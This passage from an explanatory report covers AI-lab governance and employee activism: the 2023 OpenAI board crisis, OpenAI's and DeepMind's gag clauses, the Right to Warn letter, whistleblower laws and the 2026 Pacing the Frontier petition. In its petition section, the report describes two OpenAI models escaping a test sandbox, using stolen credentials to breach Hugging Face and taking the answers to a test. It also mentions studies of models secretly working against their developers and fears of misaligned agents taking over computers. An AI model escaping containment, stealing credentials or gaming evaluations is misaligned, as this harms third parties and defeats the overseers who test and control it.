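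The staff did not see themselves as opposing safety either. According to the text in DailyAI, they wrote that their "work on AI safety and governance shapes global norms" and accused the board of putting that work at risk. This was partly rhetoric, but Campbell's testimony shows that at least one safety researcher signed for safety reasons.

WilmerHale's findings deserve some caution. The firm worked for a committee of Taylor and Summers, who got their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. OpenAI published only a summary, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence. But the finding about safety closely matches what Toner wrote roughly three months earlier, when she had no reason to protect Altman.

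The trial evidence also has problems. Witnesses were recalling events from more than two years before. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Sutskever still had a large stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Musk, who brought the suit, runs a competitor. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the court dismissed his claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The suit was over OpenAI's charitable obligations, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right to remove Altman.

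Even so, the witnesses agree that Altman was not always candid. Toner told the court there had been "no one single cause" for Altman's firing, but a pattern involving his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. Murati, who supported his return in 2023, testified that he had said opposite things to different people and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

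The clearest link to safety is the allegation in Sutskever's memo that Altman lied to Murati about a senior colleague's view. The colleague was Jason Kwon, and the question was whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. In his deposition, Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had supported it. If Altman did mislead people about a review, that was a safety problem as well as an honesty problem.

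The best-supported explanation is that the directors dismissed Altman because they did not think they could supervise him, not because they wanted to stop a particular model or slow OpenAI down. But the board could make good safety decisions only if the chief executive told it the truth. By threatening to leave, the staff therefore defeated an attempt to enforce oversight, whether or not they meant to. We cannot know whether the old board would have made OpenAI more cautious. If it had held out and the staff had moved to Microsoft, the board might have had nothing left to oversee.

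### How control changed afterwards

In March 2024 the new board added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. They knew far more about running large organisations than the directors who had left, and Sutskever blamed the rushed dismissal on the old board's inexperience. But Campbell testified that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked "the same kind of safety experience". The board also adopted new governance guidelines and opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat.

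Investors then pushed OpenAI to change its structure. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company adopted a more conventional structure without caps on profits. That December, OpenAI (2024) argued that a new structure would make the business more successful and leave the non-profit better funded. It completed the restructuring in October 2025 with the agreement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

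The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, but the legal duties of the business's directors changed. Under the old operating agreement, the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider its stated mission alongside its shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain objected that the new corporation's directors would have no duty to put the mission first. The terms Delaware secured for safety decisions only partly address this objection.

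The Foundation also has more to lose from a mass departure than its predecessor did. It owns 26% of the business, a stake that one of Microsoft's lawyers said in court was worth about $200 billion. If it dismissed a popular chief executive and half the researchers left, it could lose much of the money it plans to spend on its mission. The Foundation may also struggle to judge a chief executive independently. Nadella testified that he was not aware of the non-profit having any full-time employees before March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*.

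Safety expertise has since returned to the board. By November 2026 OpenAI listed Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, among the Foundation's directors. D'Angelo is the only remaining director who voted to remove Altman.

### What a power to dismiss depends on

Other AI developers also rely on directors who can remove the chief executive, including the directors Anthropic's trust elects. This power is useful only if enough staff will work for the replacement. OpenAI's board chose Murati as the replacement without making sure she would defend its decision, and within two days she was trying to reverse it.

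The directors could have prepared staff better, but that would have risked alerting Altman before they acted. WilmerHale criticised them for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever's fear that Altman would shut the discussions down explains much of the secrecy. If the directors had spent a month interviewing executives, Altman would probably have heard about it and could have rallied the staff before the board voted. An outside investigator who reported only to the board might have collected stronger evidence without alerting him, though news of the investigation could still have leaked.

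A board can also prepare long before it considers a particular dismissal. It can require regular reports from safety staff, so that it doesn't depend on the chief executive for information and employees know who the directors are. It can avoid acting just before a share sale. It can negotiate contracts that prevent a major partner from hiring the whole staff. However, the partner may demand something in return, and California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, restricts agreements that stop people from changing jobs.

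Another company would have to pay much more to repeat Microsoft's offer. By the time of the trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, ten times as much as in 2023. If the cost of hiring its staff had risen in proportion, Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion would have become about $250 billion. A competitor could still hire the few dozen researchers whose departure would harm OpenAI most, so a board would need to know whether those researchers would stay.

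Boards may also have more success with powers smaller than dismissal, such as blocking a release. The chief executive would stay, and most employees would keep the same job and the same boss, so staff might protest but would have much less reason to leave together. But a chief executive who conceals information can get around this power, because directors can't block a release they don't know about. The directors in 2023 believed they had this problem with Altman, and they dismissed him to solve it.

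## Demanding the right to warn, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 OpenAI's board struggled to find out what the company was doing, although many employees knew. Former employees could have told the public what worried them, but most had probably signed an agreement never to criticise OpenAI. In 2024 a small group of current and former staff asked AI developers to drop such agreements and let employees warn outsiders about danger.

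### OpenAI's exit papers

From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a "general release". In an ordinary release, departing employees give up legal claims against their employer, often in return for severance pay. OpenAI's version also contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred signers from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main terms. Signers had to keep the agreement itself secret "now and forever" and would owe OpenAI for any damage caused by breaking it. Outsiders could easily take their silence to mean that they had no complaints.

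From 2019 OpenAI also used its employees' shares to get their signatures. According to a Vox report that Hasnain quotes, the company wrote to departing employees that they had to sign within 60 days to keep their vested units, the OpenAI shares they had already earned. Refusing could cost someone millions of dollars. A California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

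Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* relays more of Vox's findings. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, leaving little time to find a lawyer. After one man refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares but said it could prevent him from selling them. Staff could usually sell only in a tender offer, so he might have waited years for any money.

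A threat like this can silence people even if the company never carries it out. Suppose a former employee holds $2 million in shares and thinks she has a 5% chance of losing them if she publishes a critical essay. Publishing has an expected cost to her of $100,000, while most of the benefit goes to other people. OpenAI says it never took back anyone's vested equity, but if nearly everyone signed and kept quiet, it had no need to.

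### How the terms became public

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI much smarter than people, announced they were leaving. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement helped explain why former staff said so little about the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left, had refused to sign it, so he had not promised to keep its terms secret.

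Altman apologised the next day, writing that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Four days later, Vox published company documents that made this harder to believe. Gizmodo reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the provision only about a month earlier, yet he had signed a letter that stated it plainly.

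An executive may sign a document without reading it closely, so the signatures do not prove that either man knew. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher by then working for its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman in an April 2025 court filing of lying to employees about how much he had known.

Employees questioned Altman and other executives about the clause at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI told former staff it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, and promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers, NBC Los Angeles reported. It also released former employees from existing clauses, except where OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*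 (2024) says this freed most of them.

Some people were still unsure what they were allowed to say. Some emails released the recipient from the clause, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. One former employee worried that the agreement's secrecy term still applied, and mentioned the release publicly only after OpenAI's human resources department gave permission. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* suggested that everyone who was free to criticise the company should say so, which would make the silence of the rest more noticeable. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but based that figure on an incomplete list of former staff, not a count of contracts.

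Even a complete release would not have let former staff describe what they had seen at work. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who ran research at METR, wrote in reply to the post that, as far as she could recall, the threat of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She thought confidentiality agreements did more to prevent criticism, because they cover almost anything a person sees inside a company. Researchers also worried that a company they criticised would stop collaborating with them or make life harder for their friends there. Barnes had sold all her OpenAI shares the year before, so people who still held theirs may have worried more about money.

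### The letter of 4 June 2024

Twelve days after OpenAI's release, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter to advanced AI companies. Four were current OpenAI employees and seven were former ones. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who had left it. All four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously, so Nanda was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

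The signers argued that AI companies know far more than the public about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have little obligation to share it. Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked for four commitments:

- Companies will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
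- Companies will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- Companies will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- Companies will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already granted much of the first request. The fourth went furthest, because it would sometimes let employees reveal company secrets. The signers accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should use an anonymous channel first once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to raise concerns publicly. They did not say who would decide whether a channel was adequate.

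### Dangerous but legal

Whistleblower protection in the US mostly covers people who report that their employer has broken a law. The signers called this insufficient because governments did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can guide amateurs through some of the steps in making a dangerous virus. Its managers then cut further testing from eight weeks to two so they can launch before a rival. In June 2024, no federal law required eight weeks of testing. An engineer who reported the decision to a federal agency would have had trouble naming a law the company had broken, and without one she might have had no protection if the company fired her.

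Lawmakers can close this gap by protecting reports of serious danger even when the conduct is legal. They can also make the dangerous conduct illegal, so that ordinary whistleblower law covers it. The main routes open to AI staff, or under discussion, now include both approaches:

| Route | Who it protects | What they can report | Where they can report it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
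| US securities rules | People who contact the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | In force; no public outcome of the OpenAI complaint |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the gravest risks at frontier developers | Specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can act | In force since January 2026 |
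| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, badly handled dangers to the public, and security lapses that could allow theft | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer | Before Congress since May 2025; apparently not passed |
| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer or public authorities; the public in limited cases | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

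The Washington Post made the complaint to the SEC public in July 2024. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede people who want to report possible violations. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. Reporting to the SEC is of limited use for safety, since the engineer in the example could do so only if the company had also, for example, told investors that it had completed tests it had skipped.

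SB 53 directly protects people who report danger, but only a small group of them. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a model evading its developer's control. The engineer would probably qualify if her job was to assess such risks, but a colleague on another team who saw the same results would not.

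That colleague might still be protected by California's general whistleblower statute, which covers any employee who reports a legal violation to the authorities. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so if the framework promised eight weeks of testing, cutting it to two could break the law. The largest developers must also give their risk staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

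The federal bill would protect many more people, including former employees, who made up eight of the letter's 13 signers. It would also stop employers from making staff sign these rights away. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The EU relies mainly on making dangerous conduct illegal. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the systemic risks they pose, so an employee can report a failure to do this as a breach. Of the rules in the table, only the EU's can protect an employee who goes to the press. The employee must generally give the authorities about three months to act first, but can go public immediately if the danger is imminent.

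### How much the letter caused

OpenAI released its former staff before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused that release. The EU had also approved the AI Act, including its whistleblower terms, by late May 2024. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter.

Company policies changed after the letter. OpenAI responded by agreeing that debate about AI was important and pointing to its existing anonymous hotline. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. The letter may have contributed to these changes, but OpenAI's embarrassment in May had already given every developer a reason to check its contracts.

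The same problem arises with American law. The whistleblowers shared the SEC complaint about OpenAI's contracts with Senator Chuck Grassley, who questioned the company about those contracts in August 2024 and introduced the federal bill the following May. In California, the state senate had passed an earlier AI safety bill with whistleblower terms, SB 1047, two weeks before the letter. The governor vetoed it and commissioned an expert report. SB 53 followed that report, in which the experts argued, much as the signers had, that releasing a model without enough testing can be dangerous without being illegal.

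The signers probably helped lawmakers by describing the gap clearly and being available to discuss it. One of them, William Saunders, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. But both American measures would have had other supporters and plenty of evidence without the letter.

The letter had much less effect at Google DeepMind. A current and a former employee had signed it, but more than two years later some of the company's British contracts still imposed a lifetime ban on criticism.

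### Sofia Liguori and DeepMind's lifelong clause

Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer, joined DeepMind in London in 2023. She used machine learning to help electricity grids route power more efficiently, according to HR News. She campaigned against Google's military contracts and helped organise a demonstration outside the office in February 2026. But she came to think that petitions were not enough. Her last day was 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). In a farewell letter titled "Stay Human", she wrote that she no longer believed Google's technology would do more good than harm.

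The next day Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. Reports differ on who made the contract's wording public. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* says that Andreas Kirsch, who had also resigned, posted the clause that day, taken from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Steinhorn credits Liguori with sharing the employment agreement. Kirsch said he had formally raised the clause with Google in September, before he resigned, but nothing changed.

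Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens of them discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted a "1984" emoji, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had removed the ban on criticism after employment from its terms for new hires.

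Existing contracts still contained the clause, and employees wanted Google to delete it. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out that a promise not to enforce a term is weaker than removing it, because managers can change their minds. On 1 December Steinhorn, who had interviewed Liguori and two union supporters, reported that the company was looking to amend the existing contracts as well. Google does not appear to have confirmed the plan publicly.

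British law already limited what the clause could do. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure can concern a danger to health and safety even if nobody has broken a law. But it has to convey information about a kind of failure listed in the Act, and going to a journalist is harder to justify than telling the employer or a regulator. An employee who says only that Google should not sell AI to armies is giving an opinion about a lawful contract and would probably get no protection.

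The clause could therefore discourage criticism like Liguori's. It could also discourage protected disclosures, since few employees would want to fight Google's lawyers over a contract. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes Kirsch as saying that contracts made staff scared to speak about AI safety. Google said that staff could raise concerns safely through dedicated channels and that it had strict policies against retaliation.

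Competition for researchers should have made this clause hard to keep once OpenAI had dropped its own. Liguori told Steinhorn that, as far as she could find, no other frontier developer had one so restrictive. But recruits can't ask a company to match a rival's contract if they haven't noticed the difference, and many employees seem not to have known what they had signed until she spoke to the BBC.

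### Trade secrets and security

AI developers have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A rival that learns which training methods worked can save months of experiments, and a criminal who learns how to get past a model's safeguards can use the model to do harm. Suppose an employee discovers a prompt that makes a model give instructions for a biological weapon, and the company refuses to fix it. If she publishes the prompt, she warns the public but also gives attackers the prompt. She could instead give it to a regulator and tell the public only that the flaw exists.

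Employees can also be wrong. Spider's Web argues that criticising an employer does not make staff impartial. They may misjudge a risk, lack context or simply dislike a lawful business decision. A false alarm from a well-known researcher could badly hurt a company before anyone checked it.

These concerns justify confidentiality agreements, but they do little to justify non-disparagement clauses. Confidentiality agreements already bar former employees from publishing training methods, so a non-disparagement clause mostly adds a ban on criticism that uses public information. Companies can already sue for defamation over damaging false statements.

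The letter's fourth request is much harder to settle, because someone has to decide when the other channels have failed. If managers decide, they can delay for as long as an investigation is awkward for them. If employees decide, a researcher who loses an ordinary argument may publish material that helps attackers. The disagreement over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how differently a company and its staff can see the same disclosure. An outside regulator is probably the best judge, if its staff understand the technology and can keep secrets. A deadline like the EU's also helps, because neither side can then decide alone when time is up.

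Barnes also liked an idea she attributed to a colleague called Paul. A company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given level of capability, and employees could publicly but anonymously attach caveats or contradictions. If six members of the safety team wrote that the company was not ready to keep its promise, readers would learn something important without seeing any technical secrets. Someone would have to verify that the comments came from employees, and members of a small team might still guess who wrote them.

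### Why a few people were enough

Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, and thousands of Google employees signed the Maven letter. By contrast, the campaign against OpenAI's exit terms needed only Kokotajlo's refusal to sign them, a few leaked documents and a reporter. Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI, so he could not add to the threat of departures (q × D(k) in the bargaining model).

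He and the other former employees succeeded because refusing would have badly hurt OpenAI's reputation and recruiting (R), while conceding would cost it little (C). OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so it lost no revenue by promising not to. Refusing would have upset almost everyone who worked there, since any employee with shares would face the same exit papers on leaving. Even employees who didn't care about AI risk therefore had a reason to complain, and they could do it at a staff meeting without joining a campaign.

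Disclosure also depends less on numbers than a threat to stop work, which is much stronger with 500 participants than with five. A contract with an executive's signature on it is as convincing from one source as from 500. The DeepMind clause became a public problem for Google within a day because a former employee could post its exact words. Thirteen signers were enough for the letter because they described what they knew from inside the companies, and well-known scientists vouched that the risks were serious.

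The signers had much less success with the letter's fourth principle, which would let employees publish confidential information without punishment when other channels fail. No major developer seems to have accepted it. Doing so would expose a company to leaks it could not predict, and the signers had not said what they would do if companies refused.

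## Petitioning government across rival companies in 2026

A developer can stop threatening former employees with the loss of their shares regardless of what its competitors do. Slowing down is harder, because a company that slows alone may lose its lead. Even employees who think the whole industry is moving too fast may not want their own employer to slow down first.

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or slow down. Each scores 6 if both slow down, but only 3 if both race, because the danger is greater. If only one races, it scores 8 and the other scores 1. Each company gains 2 points by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 3 instead of 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies to the AI companies.

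Staff at one company can't solve this problem, because if they force their employer to slow down, its score falls from 3 to 1. A government could solve it by fining any company that races. If it always catches offenders, any fine above 2 points makes slowing down the better choice for both companies. If it catches only one in ten, the fine has to exceed 20 points. The rule therefore depends heavily on ways to check what companies are doing.

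The example also assumes that both companies would rather slow down together than race. A company that expects to win, or that doubts AI is dangerous, may prefer to race.

### The months before the petition

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that in June the company suggested a system for governments and AI developers to decide together when to slow dangerous work.

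OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. According to Beatrice Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), two of its models broke out of a test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing.

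Developers were also dealing with an unpredictable government. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. A company in that position might want clearer rules even if it did not fear losing control of its models.

### What the employees requested

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition published on 28 July, says that the leading companies believe they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

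The signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI development later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Beatrice Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The signers did not say what the tools for slowing development would be, who would use them or what level of danger would justify using them.

ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, gave some readers a different impression by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up.

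Bloomberg, Fortune and Axios named many signers in their reports on the launch, but no organisers. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

### Who signed

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first evening, has 1,134 signers, 267 of whom withheld their names. The total was 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). About 86% of the August total had signed by that first evening. Bloomberg had reported earlier that staff were circulating the petition, so the organisers probably collected most of these names in private.

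| Employer | Signers on the first day | Share of all signers | Estimated share of workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% of DeepMind, or 0.1% of Alphabet |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not calculated |

The workforce shares are rough. All but Alphabet's use LinkedIn headcounts that Andrew Trask collected and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. LinkedIn counts anyone who claims to work at a company, and some of Google's signers work outside DeepMind. The signers also included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, so nobody can calculate the share of researchers who signed from these figures.

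Senior scientists signed at a much higher rate. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, two senior Google executives, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders. Several people who had challenged their employers over military work also signed, including Leo Gao and Aidan McLaughlin at OpenAI and Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch at DeepMind. Mowshowitz thought the only conspicuous absence was Elon Musk's xAI.

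### Whether this was leverage

Most staff letters put pressure on managers, but Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed this one, so their employees were mostly agreeing with their employers.

The signers had little power over the government. They did not work for it, so they could not threaten to quit as employees can in the bargaining model, and they made no other threat. Officials risked only some embarrassment (R) if they ignored a warning from the people who build AI. The cost of agreeing (C) looked high to the administration. It had argued that international AI governance would hobble the US against China, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes.

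The petition is better understood as expert testimony, because it gave politicians evidence that people with inside knowledge were worried. Congressman Ted Lieu linked it to his proposal for an AI "kill switch". On 4 August, Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it in a statement calling for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

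Executives' signatures made that testimony more impressive, because their companies could lose money if governments slowed development. But those signatures also made it hard to tell how many employees would have signed against their managers' wishes. The two companies that endorsed the petition supplied 76% of the signers. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day Mark Zuckerberg complained that rivals' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta's 62 signers may therefore have taken a bigger risk than Anthropic's 533, though Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, which may partly explain its higher count.

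The petition could still help staff put pressure on managers later. If OpenAI refused to join a pacing scheme, its employees could quote the company's endorsement. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the petition because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. A Google researcher who is told that OpenAI would never agree to slow down can now point to the signature of OpenAI's chief scientist, although he has not promised to slow down under any particular conditions.

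### Objections to the petition

Beatrice Nolan called the wording "slightly vague", and people with very different views were able to sign it. Gao thought companies had to slow the race to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it was negligent to have no plan for one.

Mowshowitz regards this breadth as the petition's main achievement. He would have gone further, particularly in describing the risk of human extinction, but he argues that the petition said about as much as it could without losing important signers. It asked for preparation instead of immediate action, wrote of "pacing" instead of a "pause", and did not spell out the worst dangers. Someone who doubts that a slowdown is needed can still want the option. Mowshowitz argues that if governments wait until the need is obvious, they will have no time to build good tools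 and will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse ones.

This is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't show how many of the signers would support a slowdown if one were proposed. The request is also modest enough that a government could set up a working group on pacing tools and claim to have done what the signers wanted.

Employees who signed also took little risk if they were publicly agreeing with their chief executive, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would give up. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* called the petition a gesture that its signers must have known was futile, given the administration's hostility to international cooperation. Some of the 267 anonymous signers presumably did see a risk, and officials can still learn from a chief scientist's signature what that scientist is willing to say in public.

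Other critics doubted the companies' motives. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The usual reply, that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, is only partly convincing. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, so a developer can slow down alone for a while. Mowshowitz thinks each company would even benefit individually from shifting more resources to safety.

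Critics also suspected the largest developers of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Four days before the petition, a Microsoft-led group of companies had published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They argued that relying on a few closed models also creates risks. OpenAI later signed the letter. The positions in the letter and the petition are compatible, since a government can allow open models and still prepare to limit the pace of new ones, but officials were hearing very different advice about what would make AI safe.

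The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signers had requested an international effort, which is the right answer in principle, but they did not explain how to get China to join or how to check that it complied.

Competitors also risk breaking antitrust law if they agree among themselves to delay their products, whatever their reasons. Petitioning the government together is much safer, because US law generally allows competitors to lobby jointly, even for rules that would reduce competition between them. That is a good reason to address Washington first, but a joint petition would not protect a private agreement between the companies.

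### Amodei's essay in September

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the petition, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly, without halting training. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

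Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it increasingly helped build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei did not give the petition as a reason for his call, although he borrowed its name and linked to it. Anthropic had called for the ability to slow down before the petition appeared. Jacob Coxon's resignation, shortly before the essay, had also drawn attention to staff fears. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) mentions researchers' departures as background to Amodei's call. The petition may have persuaded him that other companies' leaders would respond well, but there is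 little public evidence for this.

Altman said he agreed, promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, and said that pacing had been a major topic inside the company for weeks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was less impressed. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown might suit it, and he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. The petition is less open to this criticism than Amodei's first step, because its signers wanted the government to support the work. In a later essay, Amodei accepted part of this criticism, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies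 as a complete solution.

### Whether the companies admitted the evaluators

An evaluator inside a company can check whether it keeps its promises. In the two-developer example, this raises the chance of catching a developer that races.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such arrangements, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

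In October Anthropic also gave six researchers from METR company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of a model's design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The written terms are strong, but Anthropic still redacted much of the evidence in METR's November assessment.

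OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether its models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
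- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

This falls well short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of groups but points out that they can't read the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain staff. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. OpenAI says it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, and calls these agreements a first phase.

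The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October saw the agreements as a retreat. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that in his last week he asked colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating for access Altman had already promised, and that nobody had a good answer.

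Anthropic has come much closer than OpenAI to providing the full access each promised, but Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that neither company is doing so, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

These commitments came from Amodei's essay, and the petitioners had not mentioned evaluators. Employees may have influenced the commitments indirectly through the job market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He claims that those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have named it. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a safety practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic. OpenAI's managers can't easily tell which candidates are sincere,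 so they may respond whether or not the candidates mean it.

### What governments did

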